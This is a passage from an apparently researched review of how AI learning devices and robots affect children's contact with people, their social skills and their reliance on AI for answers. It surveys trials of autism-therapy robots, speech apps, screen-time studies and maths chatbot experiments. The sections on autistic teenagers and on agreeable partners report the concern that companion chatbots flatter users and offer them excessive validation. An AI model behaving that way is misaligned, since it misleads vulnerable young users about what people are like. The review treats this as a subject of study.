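Researchers have hardly begun to examine how these devices affect contact in nurseries. Xu recruited children for the 2022 experiment through child-care centres, and the Cambridge team filmed at children's centres, but neither followed a nursery group through an ordinary day. Nursery staff divide their attention among many children. A device that read to one child while a member of staff sat with the others might free some adult time, as defenders expect the devices to do in schools.

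A nursery is a harder setting for the technology than a home. ELLA struggled when a few family members were talking in the background, and Gabbo sometimes confused a child with a parent when only the two of them were present. In a room full of four-year-olds, staff would probably have to do what the families did and take the child and the device somewhere quiet. That would separate the child from the other children as well as from the adults.

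Children may lose less when a nursery uses a device for a story the teacher would have read to everyone than when it uses one while they would have been telling stories to each other. In the meta-analysis of interactive reading, the benefit to children's storytelling was 0.68 standard deviations when their partners were other children, but only 0.16 when their partners were teachers. These averages come from different studies, and a teacher may have been reading to a whole class, so the difference may not hold in a direct comparison.

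## Therapy tools and time with therapists

A school has to put an adult in front of a class, but a child who needs a speech therapist may have to wait for one. Dadgar, Ennis and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-driven technologies for managing pediatric speech and language therapy*, write that demand for this therapy is high and accessible services are limited. The case for AI learning devices is perhaps strongest here, but children who already have a therapist could still lose time with them, depending on which part of the therapist's work the tool takes over.

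### What the tools do, and who is in the room

Children with speech sound disorder need to practise often, and some tools are designed for practice at home between appointments. *Self‐Supervised App‐Based Speech Training for Children With Speech Sound Disorder* (Strömbergsson, Edlund and colleagues, 2025) studied one such app, Pop2TalkNordic, with four Swedish children aged four to six. The children supervised their own training, so by design no therapist or parent had to lead it. An app like this mainly saves parents' time, since therapists aren't present for home practice. But *Parental Perspectives and Experiences of Working With Speech and Language Therapists* (Pritchard, Stojanovik and colleagues, 2026) reports that therapists consider parents' help with home practice essential to progress, and that a good relationship with the therapist helps parents keep it up. If an app makes the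 parent's help unnecessary, the parent and therapist also have less to discuss.

Other tools are used during therapy sessions. For example, a robot shows the child a gesture, waits for the child to copy it, then offers praise or asks for another try. A therapist is normally present and often controls or corrects the robot.

Assessment tools analyse a child's speech or behaviour. Dadgar and colleagues reviewed 30 studies that used speech recognition and other audio processing to support speech therapy. A child can make a recording at home with nobody listening, so software that scores recordings could replace part of an appointment. Autism is harder to assess by machine. *Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy (RAAT)*, a review of research on robots, describes using them to diagnose it as still challenging.

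Tools that help with communication differ most in whom they involve. *AutiHero* (2025) presents a system that parents use to create personalised stories about social situations for their autistic children. *SocialWise* (Tang, 2025) describes a tool that lets autistic people use a language model to rehearse scenes such as ordering food, by text or voice. It gives them immediate feedback and is designed to work without a specialist.

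### Robots in autism therapy

Most early studies of robots and autistic children lasted minutes and measured how the children behaved towards the robot. Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018) put a robot in the homes of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12 for a month (*Improving social skills in children with ASD*). Each day it told a story and ran games on a touch screen for up to half an hour. A caregiver, usually the mother, took part in every session. In one game, the child built a rocket while the caregiver looked away, then had to explain to the caregiver how to build the same one. The robot also looked at the screen and then at the caregiver, to get the child to look at the caregiver too.

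Families averaged 23 sessions of about 28 minutes, nearly 11 hours over the month. The robot didn't replace therapists, because the children kept their usual special education services. It may have added time with the caregiver, depending on what they would otherwise have done with that time. Siblings may have lost some contact, because the researchers gave them robotic toys to keep them from interrupting, much as families hushed siblings when the reading robot ELLA was in use.

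A researcher tested the children without the robot on joint attention skills, such as following another person's gaze. Among the nine children with usable results, the average score rose from 15.7 on the robot's first day to 20.9 on its last. It had not risen in the month before the robot arrived. A month after the robot left, the average was 18.2. About half the gain had been lost, and the rest was not statistically significant.

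That earlier month was the study's only comparison. No other group played the same games with a caregiver but without the robot, so a daily half hour of structured play with a parent might explain much of the gain. The children also took the same test four times and may have improved through practice. If playing with the caregiver mattered most, the robot helped by getting the child and caregiver to play together.

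The European project DREAM gave the robot more of the therapist's role. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Romania that randomly assigned 70 autistic children, aged three to six, to practise imitation, joint attention and turn-taking with either a therapist or NAO, a small humanoid robot. Sixty-one continued past the first assessment. Both groups followed the same scripts, and the recordings total about five hours per child.

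In both groups, a therapist sat at the side of the table. In the robot group, a second therapist sat behind the child and corrected the responses of the robot, NAO, when its software misread what the child had done. In the other group, a second person took NAO's place as the child's partner in the exercises. Both groups seem to have had two adults in the room, so a clinic that copied this arrangement would save no staff time and would also have to pay for the robot.

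The clinical results, which appeared in December 2025, covered 69 children and 12 sessions, whereas Billing and colleagues had reported 61 children and eight sessions. Byford reports in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* that the children with the robot improved as much as those in conventional therapy and were more engaged. A second trial of 63 children, with five sessions and a portable robot suited to schools or homes, also found equivalent outcomes. A human therapist supervised the robot sessions.

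Neither trial had a group without therapy, a limit the researchers pointed out, according to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026). Equal results could mean that both treatments worked, or that both groups improved with age and other help they were getting. The Star also reports that children in the second trial imitated the robot more than a person. That makes NAO a good practice partner, but therapists want children to learn from people.

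Other randomised trials compare robots with different amounts of human help. The largest described below is a Dutch trial by van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues (2021), *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism*. Physician's Weekly reports its results. Pivotal Response Treatment uses play and the child's own interests to encourage communication. The review *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes a smaller trial by Marino and colleagues. Hedrih (2025), in *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children*, reports a trial with three groups.

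| Trial | Children | With the robot | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues | 73, aged 3–8 | Pivotal Response Treatment plus robot | Same treatment without robot, or usual care | No difference in general social skills straight after treatment; largest gains with robot three months later |
| Marino and colleagues | 14 | Ten group therapy sessions plus robot | Same sessions without robot | Greater gains in socio-emotional skills with robot |
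| Trial reported by Hedrih | 60 | Robot programme | Human therapist, or a control group | Greatest gains in communication with robot |

In the first two trials, the robot was added to treatment led by people, so even a clear success would not show that it could work without them. The Dutch result is also less clear than *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* suggests. The paper reports that the robot group improved more than the other two, but doesn't mention that the groups did not differ when treatment ended.

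The third trial comes closest to testing replacement. It was small, and the researchers did not check whether the gains lasted, which matters because much of the gain in the 2018 home study faded within a month. Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, nevertheless uses the finding to recommend putting one client at a robot station for half an hour, twice in a week, and checking eye contact before and after. The recommendation leaves out what the client would otherwise be doing. If both half hours replace time with a person, the client loses an hour of human contact that week.

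Some researchers compare robots with no treatment. A trial registered with ISRCTN alternates robot training in everyday routines, such as brushing teeth, with phases of no training. This can show families on a waiting list whether the robot is better than waiting, but not whether it is better than an hour with a person. Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025), who studied therapy dogs for children with autism or Down syndrome, warn that comparisons with no treatment or usual treatment can inflate the apparent effect of therapy with animals. Their trial therefore included a group with a robot dog, as well as groups with a real dog and with no treatment. The same warning applies to trials of robots, since any child may respond to five sessions of something new.

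### Speech therapy at home

The evidence on AI speech and language therapy is thinner. *Implementation of a Generative AI-Powered Digital Interactive Platform for Clinical Language Therapy* reports a pilot with 22 children aged 2 to 12 who had language delay, sometimes related to autism. They trained at home for six weeks with tablet software meant to extend clinical therapy, not replace it. Nineteen finished, and only the five children who used the software for more than 15 hours in total (at least 21 minutes a day) made significant gains.

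The pilot's researchers call this a threshold effect, but the other groups had only four or five children each, too few to rule out smaller gains. The pilot also had no comparison group. Parents who could keep a child practising for 15 hours may also have had more time to sit and talk with the child, which could account for some of the benefit.

*Efficacy of Digital Speech Therapy for Poststroke Dysarthria* found that a smartphone app improved adult stroke survivors' speech about as much as conventional therapy, which in this trial meant a workbook. Because the trial compared the app with paper exercises, it doesn't show whether a clinic should use an app in place of a therapist, least of all for children who are still learning to talk.

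### A tablet for two people

*AACessTalk* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system meant to increase conversation between parents and minimally verbal autistic children, who speak only a few words or fixed phrases. The parent and child share a tablet and press a button to pass the turn. On the parent's turn, a language model suggests how to respond and gives an example sentence. On the child's turn, it supplies picture cards that fit the conversation, and a synthetic voice reads aloud the cards the child chooses.

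Eleven pairs in South Korea used the system for two weeks. They had 232 conversations of about four minutes each, or roughly six minutes a day per pair. Parents followed the suggestions in 78% of their turns. Children took about twice as long over a turn as their parents. One parent used to answer for the child, but learned to wait after the child stopped the parent's hand from reaching for the button.

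One card let the child ask, "How about you, Mom?" Ten of the eleven children chose it at least once, though every parent had expected it to go unused. One mother, who was used to asking all the questions, told her son about her own feelings for the first time. She also realised that although she had chatted to him constantly when he was a baby, she had stopped after his diagnosis, long before any device arrived. She had given him only simple commands because she thought conversation was impossible.

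Some parents doubted that their children always meant to communicate, because the children seemed to enjoy the cards as a game. Choi and colleagues also had no comparison group, sent families a reminder every morning and recruited through a single autism expert. The evidence that talk increased comes largely from parents' accounts, and part of those six minutes may have replaced other time together. Even so, the tool's design makes displacing the parent difficult, because the conversation stops if nobody takes the other turn.

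The tablet's advice could affect parents' own contact with therapists. Only one parent had ever had feedback on how they talked with their child, so for the others it did not replace advice from a person. The parents also found criticism easier to take from a machine than from a person. If a therapist later offers to watch them talk with their child, some may feel they no longer need it.

### Waiting lists

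EMJ's *Social Robot Therapy for Autism Treatment Shows Promise* suggests that portable robots could shorten waiting times where specialists are scarce. Tang makes a similar case for SocialWise, arguing that because cost, geography and a shortage of providers limit access to speech therapy, an alternative has to work "without specialist oversight".

The trials support this only in part. A therapist was in charge of the DREAM robots, so a town without therapists could not reproduce those results by buying robots. The evidence for tools that a family could use while waiting, such as a speech app, comes from much smaller studies. *Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy (RAAT)* suggests a middle option in which a robot carries out tasks that a specialist has prepared remotely, but says this needs more research and more advanced robots.

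When a tool saves a therapist's time, some children may gain time with the therapist at the expense of others. Suppose a therapist sees 20 children for an hour a week each while another 20 wait. An app takes over the repetitive drills, so she halves her sessions and sees all 40. She still spends 20 hours a week with children, but the first 20 each lose half an hour with her and the other 20 each gain half an hour. If the app handles the drills well, the first group may be no worse off.

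If the therapist then leaves, her manager may struggle to justify replacing her without a waiting list, particularly if all 40 children already have the app. An insurer could likewise approve fewer hours with a person. The app would then have helped to displace a therapist, much as critics fear that software will displace teachers. A headline that robots work as well as therapists would make such decisions easier to defend, even though the robots in DREAM needed therapists to run them.

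Low-cost speech assessment software might also have the opposite effect, by finding children whom nobody had referred. That would lengthen the waiting list and strengthen the case for hiring therapists. To find out which happens, researchers would need the same kind of comparison as for schools, covering staff posts, session lengths and the hours that insurers approve. Waiting-list length would be a poor measure because it falls both when a clinic hires a therapist and when the clinic starts counting children with an app as treated.

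### The patient machine

Another worry is that companion chatbots, as distinct from therapy tools, could reinforce inaccurate social expectations in autistic teenagers by offering them more patience, interest and validation than human relationships do. Saha and colleagues raise this possibility in their review and cite one of its 100 studies in support. They also list disabled young people among the groups that researchers have studied too little.

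Social skills that a child practises with a patient simulation may plausibly fail to carry over to real people. A boy can take two minutes to order from a simulated café worker, but if he takes that long in a real café with a queue behind him, the worker may sigh or talk over him. But human therapists are also far more patient than most people, and they too have to check that what a child learns with them carries over to the playground. A designer could also make the simulated worker hurry or misunderstand, which it would be awkward to ask a classmate to do.

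Studies of younger children give only indirect evidence. The children in the 2018 home study responded better to an adult after a month with a tireless robot, which counts somewhat against the worry, though a caregiver had been playing alongside them. Children imitated robots more in the second DREAM trial, which fits the idea that some find a machine easier to deal with, but it doesn't show that they went on to expect the same ease from people. To test this directly, researchers would ask autistic teenagers how they think a stranger or a classmate would react in various situations, before and after several months of practice with either an AI or a person. They would then need to see how each group copes when somebody actually loses patience.

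## Effects on social skills

If AI learning devices reduce children's contact with people, children might become worse at making friends, reading faces or settling arguments. Nobody yet knows whether this happens. As of December 2026, no study lasting months or years appears to have compared the social development of children who use these devices with that of similar children who don't. Çeri and Yılmaz (2026), in *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, reviewed research on digital media and AI in early childhood and found little direct evidence about AI and children aged five or under. They call for long-term studies of everyday use.

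The nearest evidence comes from television, tablets, phones and video games. None of the studies in the next part tested an AI learning device.

### Evidence from other screens

A meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* by Roberta Vasconcellos of Australian Catholic University and colleagues combined 117 studies of 292,739 children, according to the University of Queensland's *Children's screen time and socio-emotional problems fuel each other over time* (2025). The Sector's *Screen time and children's mental health* reports that every study followed children for at least six months, so the researchers could examine whether screen use or socioemotional problems, such as anxiety and aggression, came first.

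| What came first | What it predicted | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen use of any kind | Socioemotional problems | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Socioemotional problems | Screen use of any kind | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Gaming | Socioemotional problems | 0.32 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
| Socioemotional problems | Gaming | 0.44 | 0.29 to 0.60 |

A coefficient of 0.06 is small when read in standard deviations. A child in the middle of a group of 100 who used screens one standard deviation more than average would later rank about two places higher for problems. For gaming, the same calculation gives about 13 places.

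The main weakness is that nobody assigned screen time at random, so something else could cause both the screen time and the socioemotional problems, and knowing which came first doesn't rule that out. For example, a divorce might lead a boy to play more video games in the spring and make him anxious by the autumn. Socioemotional problems are also not the same as poor social skills, since an anxious girl may be a considerate friend.

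The link from children's problems to screen use matters for future research on AI. If anxious children seek out a patient chatbot, researchers who survey children will find more anxiety among its users even if the chatbot has no effect on them.

*Kids These Days* (Downey and Gibbs, 2020) compared two large groups of American children, one from 1998 and one from 2010. Teachers' and parents' ratings of face-to-face social skills were no lower for the later group, even after the researchers allowed for family characteristics and screen time.

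The weakness here is the ratings, because a teacher may judge a child against others she has taught recently. If a whole generation became slightly worse at sharing, her idea of a normal five-year-old could shift too, leaving the average rating unchanged. *Kids these days and kids those days*, by Frye, Anthony and colleagues, discusses the related problem of norms for such rating scales going out of date when the general level of a skill changes. The ratings could also be too low if teachers share Downey's suspicion of the young.

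Downey and Gibbs also compared children within each group, which largely avoids this problem because teachers rated heavy and light screen users in the same years. Social skills developed similarly in heavy and light users, except that children who went online for gaming or social networking many times a day had lower skills. Again, these children may have gone online because they found it hard to get along with playmates.

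In *Five days at outdoor education camp without screens improves preteen skills*, Uhls, Michikyan and colleagues (2014) tested 51 sixth-graders from a Californian school, aged about 12, who spent five days at a nature camp without screens. The children shared cabins, hiked and built emergency shelters together. Another 54 sixth-graders from the same school had an ordinary week of lessons and media use. On Monday and Friday, both groups named the emotions in 48 photographs of faces, each shown for two seconds, and described the feelings of actors in video scenes with the words removed.

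The camp group's errors on the faces fell from 14.0 to 9.4, while the school group's fell from 12.2 to 9.8, probably through practice. On the videos, the camp group's score rose from 26% to 31% and the school group's stayed at 28%. The camp group improved significantly more on both tests, but it had started behind on both. The groups finished less than half an error apart on the faces, so part of the camp group's larger gain may have been catching up. Catching up explains the video result less well, because the camp group went from two points behind to three points ahead.

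The biggest difficulty is that the camp changed several things at once, and Uhls and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of living in a group, being in nature and having no screens. They think the extra time face to face mattered most, since there is no obvious reason why being in nature would make children better at reading expressions. That is plausible, but a camp with just as much company and an hour of television each evening might have worked equally well. The researchers also tested the children before they left camp, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

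### Less practice

A device could weaken children's social skills by leaving them with less practice, but only if it reduces the kind of contact with people that teaches those skills.

The camp study gives some support to the idea that contact teaches children to read emotions. Uhls and colleagues also cite research in which children who cooperated more with a sibling in their third year were better at naming and understanding emotions in their fourth. Positive behaviour towards siblings still predicted this understanding at age six. But children who already understand other people's feelings probably find it easier to cooperate, so this research doesn't show that practice alone made the difference.

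Even if practice matters, a modest loss may have little effect. The children in the camp study normally spent about four and a half hours a day outside school texting, watching television and playing video games. The camp removed all of that and kept them with classmates from morning to night. AI users in the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey had used AI for only about an hour the day before, and probably not all of that time would otherwise have been spent with people. A small daily loss could still add up over years, particularly for a child with few other chances to practise, such as an only child who gives up her one weekly visit to a friend.

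Children can also lose practice in social skills while sitting next to each other. In their review, Saha and colleagues describe a study in which students who worked with AI peers felt less cohesive as a group and said that the AI gave answers instead of collaborating. In another study, children worked together with AI support, but one child often ended up doing the work, and the AI's rapid prompts interrupted the discussion. Some children also went quiet when classmates used an AI's answer to dismiss what they had said. A time diary would record all of this as time with other children, even though a group that lets a chatbot settle its disagreements gets little practice in persuading one another or giving way.

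Nobody followed these groups to see whether the children became worse at collaborating. The problem may also come from how the tools take part. A device that spoke only when asked would interrupt less, though a confident child could still use its answer to end an argument.

### Habits carried from machines to people

A child who talks to a device may pick up habits from it even if she talks to people as much as before. Since the first smart speakers, parents have worried that giving orders to a machine would make children bossy, and some researchers have called for a "politeness mode".

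In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether such habits carry over, using a word that children could not have learned anywhere else. Twenty-two children aged five to ten chatted with an animated character on a tablet. A hidden researcher supplied the character's lines, which a synthetic voice read out. The character explained that it sometimes began to speak very slowly and that the child could say "bungo" to speed it up. All the children learned to do this, 14 of them without a reminder.

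The children then talked with a different character, a parent and a researcher they didn't know. Each partner slowed down at some point without mentioning the word. Parents repeated the test at home and emailed a description of what happened.

| Conversation partner | Children tested | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|---|
| Second character | 22 | 17 (77%) |
| Parent, in the laboratory | 19 | 13 (68%) |
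| Parent, at home | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 22 | 4 (18%) |

Of the 13 children who said "bungo" to a parent, 11 did so playfully or affectionately, whereas the children said it to the second character in a matter-of-fact way. One girl smiled as she told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" Several parents said it had become a private joke they shared with their child. Most children could tell that the habit didn't belong with the researcher and waited politely through the very slow questions, though some grinned or glanced at their parent.

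The experiment was small, its laboratory part lasted about 46 minutes, and the children learned only one strange word. "Bungo" stands out, so a child can easily remember that it belongs to the machine, but she might not notice that she has stopped saying "please" or started talking over people. In the University of Washington's *Alexa, Siri make kids bossier* (2021), Alexis Hiniker says agents might still subtly influence children's choice of words or tone of voice. To test this, researchers would need to record children's ordinary conversations before and after months of use.

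The habits may also have changed with the technology. Older voice assistants worked best with short commands, which gave children a reason to be blunt. Language models can understand long, polite or roundabout requests, so children have less reason to be blunt with them. But the models usually answer rude requests just as readily, whereas a friend might walk away. It is therefore uncertain whether children learn different manners from the newer devices, and the "bungo" experiment can't settle the question.

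### Expectations set by an agreeable partner

A child who uses a patient chatbot could come to expect too much of people, even if the child's manners stay good. After months with one, a boy might take a friend's ordinary disagreement as a rejection. This concern has been raised about autistic teenagers, but it applies to other children too.

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) raises this concern about teenagers, who are forming their identities and care a great deal about belonging. It warns that relationships that feel social but lack reciprocity could displace real ones and weaken the skills teenagers are meant to develop, and it notes that research on the effects lags behind the products. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* describes a similar worry about people in general, that a flattering AI companion could lead them to dismiss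 other people's feedback or stop seeking it.

Direct evidence is scarce even for companion chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) identifies a four-week randomised trial and a 12-month study as the strongest research on whether these chatbots worsen social skills or replace socialising, and notes that neither had a comparison group without AI. A trial in which everyone uses a chatbot can compare chatbot designs, but it can't show how participants would have fared without one.

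The "bungo" experiment gives some reason to doubt that children easily transfer their expectations of machines to people. Six of the 19 children tested with a parent were surprised or sceptical when the parent behaved like the character, and two were annoyed. One girl looked into the camera and asked, "Can someone help her?" These children expected different things from a person and a machine. But they had only just encountered the machine, and it didn't flatter them or claim to be their friend. A teenager who confides in a chatbot every night might distinguish between the two less clearly.

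A child might also understand that chatbots and people behave differently and still prefer the chatbot. For example, a girl might take her stories to the chatbot because she knows that her friends will argue with her and it won't. She would then get less practice with people, even though her expectations of them are accurate. Teaching her that the chatbot isn't human would not help, because she already knows.

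Designers also choose how agreeable a device is. A device could ask for its own turn, lose a game or explain why it disagrees. If children develop social skills by having to adjust to somebody else, such a device might preserve some of that practice. Çeri and Yılmaz would probably object that the adjustment has to be mutual. They argue that genuine reciprocity requires both sides' feelings to change in response to each other, and that AI can only imitate it. But a child learns partly from how a partner behaves, and researchers haven't established how much of the learning depends on what the partner feels.

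### Devices that prompt or rehearse social behaviour

Devices can also help children get on with people. *Lilo* cites a 2018 study in which a robot intervened in young children's quarrels and prompted them to settle the conflict more constructively. This is close to the opposite of displacement, because the children were still dealing with each other. If they later needed the robot to make peace, that would be over-reliance, so a good test would also check how they handle quarrels once the robot is gone.

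Other programs let children practise responding to social situations. *Lilo* describes FearNot!, an earlier program in which children watched animated episodes of bullying and advised the victim as an "invisible friend". Research on it suggested that simulated scenes could encourage empathy and make children more willing to step in when they saw bullying. A simulation may offer practice that people cannot, because a teacher can't ask a real child to be bullied for an exercise. Some teenagers already use general products to practise social interactions; *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey in which 18% of teens used AI companions for this.

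Hiniker and colleagues suggest that agents could teach more useful phrases than "bungo". A device might show children how to name their feelings, wait for a gap before speaking or check that they have understood someone, and parents could use the same phrases at home. Children would probably learn the words quickly, but it is much harder to know when to tell a friend "I feel left out" and to cope with the reply.

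*Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence in favour of devices. It combined 66 studies with 3,468 participants and found an average improvement of 0.32 standard deviations in social and emotional skills. For social skills such as communication and reciprocity, the average was 0.36 (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.61). Typically developing children also benefited, with an average improvement of 0.28 in social and emotional skills combined, so the effect wasn't limited to children with special needs, such as the autistic children in the robot therapy trials.

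The results behind these averages varied widely, and about 91% of that variation came from differences between the studies rather than chance. Of the 66 studies, 27 had a high risk of bias in how they assigned children to groups. Some also counted turn-taking, cooperation or trust towards the robot as a social outcome, though these may not carry over to people. Autism research has stronger examples of skills that do. *Pediatric social robotics in ASD* cites a study in which a robot partner increased the speech that children initiated towards humans by 26%.

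The effect seems to depend on the robot's role. Robots that acted as peers or companions improved social skills by 0.62 standard deviations on average, whereas robots that acted as tutors had no significant effect. Most AI learning devices teach a subject, so the results for tutors are probably more relevant to them. Those results give little reason to expect that an AI maths tutor would also improve children's friendships.

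The meta-analysis also has little evidence on long-term use. Of the 118 results that Zhang and colleagues sorted by how long the children interacted with the robot, 90 involved 90 minutes or less. The paper sometimes calls these times session lengths, so some children may have spent longer with the robot over several sessions. Only 13 of all 166 results involved generative AI, and two of those measured social skills. A device could plausibly improve children's behaviour during an hour of planned activities and still displace useful contact with people if a family leaves it switched on for a year.

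### How far the older findings carry over

Çeri and Yılmaz point out that screen time doesn't distinguish a child who watches a fixed video for an hour from one who spends the hour talking with an AI that adapts to her. They propose a spectrum of media from passive viewing to AI, along which mental engagement tends to rise and opportunities for real social contact tend to fall. They present this as an untested model. They also stress that the effect depends on what the device replaces, so a child doesn't necessarily lose contact by moving along the spectrum.

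The older findings on screen use apply best to lost social practice, because a child alone in a bedroom misses time with playmates whether they are watching television or using a talking toy. Screen use has a small average link with later problems, and heavy and light users show similar social development, which suggests that moderate use of a new device need not do great harm. These findings may be too reassuring, though, because studies of television mainly concern time displacement. An AI device that can answer a question about a quarrel at school may also cause functional displacement by replacing a person the child would have asked.

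Research on television is much less useful for understanding effects on habits and expectations. Children do pick up words from television characters, but a television character can't reward a child's rudeness by obeying or agree with everything the child says. The "bungo" experiment had only 22 children, but it is more relevant here than the large studies of screen use because its characters replied to what each child said.

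Video games are perhaps the closest of the older media to AI learning devices, since they respond to the player. Somewhat worryingly, Vasconcellos and colleagues found much stronger links for gaming than for screens in general, and Downey and Gibbs found lower social skills among children who often gamed or used social networks online. But many games, like social networks, involve other people, so responsiveness can't be the whole explanation. Games and networks also give children strong reasons to keep coming back, which a fractions program used twice a week does not. In that respect, a talking toy or a general-purpose chatbot may resemble a game more closely than an adaptive practice program does.

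## Over-reliance on AI for answers and for company

Children have little reason to use adaptive practice programs for longer than they must, but they have plenty of reason to take shortcuts, because they can't move on until they enter the right answer. The programs typically offer several hints for each step, starting with a general pointer and ending with the answer. Around 2000, Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon University studied pupils using a geometry program and found that many clicked straight through the hints to the answer, which researchers came to call help abuse.

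In 2004 Ryan Baker and colleagues reported that pupils who often exploited a program's hints, or guessed systematically, scored lower on a later test than pupils with similar starting knowledge who never did. The shortcuts may not have caused all the difference, since a pupil who has given up on maths may both click through and learn little. It can also be sensible to stop at the last hint and work out why it is right. Designers slowed abuse of hints by adding a delay between them.

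A pupil can get around a delay by pasting the problem into a chatbot. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in ten years of records from ALEKS, an adaptive maths program from the US publisher McGraw Hill, where four of the five researchers work. They compared word problems, which a student can copy into a chatbot in seconds, with problems that require the student to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high-school pupils spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems. It fell by 27% among college students and 9% among middle-school pupils, with no detectable change in Grade 5 (about age 10).

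On a college placement test that uses the same system, students answered word problems faster only when nobody was supervising them, which points to AI use rather than greater skill. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a student who would once have had a 60% chance of getting the problem right, that means about 53%. The confidence interval is wide, from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds, and the researchers couldn't see which students had used AI. They also tested this only in people entering college, so the study shows that schoolchildren spent less time on problems but not whether they forgot more as a result.

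### Practice with a chatbot, an exam without one

An experiment at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023 provides stronger evidence about schoolchildren. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the results for nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty maths classes. Some classes used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutor chatbot instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also supplied the tutor with the correct answer to each problem and a list of common mistakes. Both chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-4. The remaining classes practised with their notes and textbooks.

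Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. The teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam with no notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised. The scores here come from an early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and are adjusted for pupils' earlier grades and other differences between classes.

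| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower in the exam, a difference of 5.4 points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 10). Pupils with the tutor chatbot scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice but did no better in the exam. The tutor's true effect on exam scores could be anything from a drop of about 3 points to a gain of about 2.

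A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were working well. In the Korean writing classes, correct sentences on the screen similarly hid how little weaker pupils would remember. The Turkish pupils also misjudged their own progress. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they had.

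Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils were copying answers from the ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, using it as a "crutch". Pupils' most common message was a request for the answer. The chatbot's arithmetic slips also hurt their practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although pupils of that age can usually spot a wrong sum. The researchers also considered whether the chatbot had harmed pupils by teaching them bad methods, since it was right only 51% of the time when asked for the answer to each practice problem ten times. They found no sign that pupils did especially badly in the exam on the kinds of problem where its reasoning tended to fail, as they should have if bad methods were the cause.

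The exam came straight after the practice, so it shows that these pupils learned less from a session, not that they lost skills they already had. The experiment also can't show whether withholding answers or including the teachers' notes protected the other pupils, because their tutor did both. The researchers collected scores, surveys and every message to the chatbots, but they did not record what pupils asked the teacher or one another. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of over-reliance on AI for answers, but none about whether AI displaces contact with people.

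### What newer trials have found

Current models rarely get school maths wrong, but that may not make copying from them less harmful. A pupil who copies a right answer gets no more practice than one who copies a wrong answer, and has less reason to check it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of studies with university students, found no significant difference in learning between GPT-3.5 and the much stronger GPT-4. But both models are old, and newer ones may also be better at following instructions to act as a tutor.

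*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result for schoolchildren. The researchers tested Medly, an AI tutor for science GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at about 16. They randomly assigned pupils in Years 9 and 10, mostly aged 13 to 15, either a half-hour Medly activity each week for four weeks or half an hour of revising the same topic however they liked. On a test with new questions, the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the other group 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations.

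This result contradicts any general claim that children learn less when they practise with AI. But 31% of the pupils who took the first test did not take the second, and more dropped out of the revision group than the Medly group, which could have skewed the comparison. Medly also gave pupils a set task, while the others organised their own revision, so some of the gain may have come from the structure. And pupils used Medly to practise written answers, which it marked against exam criteria. This is very different from asking AI for the answer, although teachers reported that some pupils were more willing than others to work through the reasoning.

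Two experiments with older students point in different directions. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports the one closer to the Turkish result, in which 153 students on a course in mathematical proof, a subject usually taught at university, got access to AI help either earlier or later in the term. Those with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On an exam without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the others 71.52, a difference that could be due to chance. Better homework scores again did not lead to better exam results, but early access did no detectable harm to learning either.

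*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI during one study session raised US undergraduates' scores on the test that followed by 7.2 percentage points. Students without AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly. The advantage later faded. Students with AI access may have been more likely to break the rules during the first test, which would make the immediate gain look larger than it was.

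Bastani's group has since tried to make a tutor better at keeping pupils working. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had a chatbot that held back answers until they had made a substantial effort. For half of them, software also chose the difficulty of each new problem, based partly on a language model that classified their messages as attempts to understand a concept or just requests for the answer. The rest got problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard.

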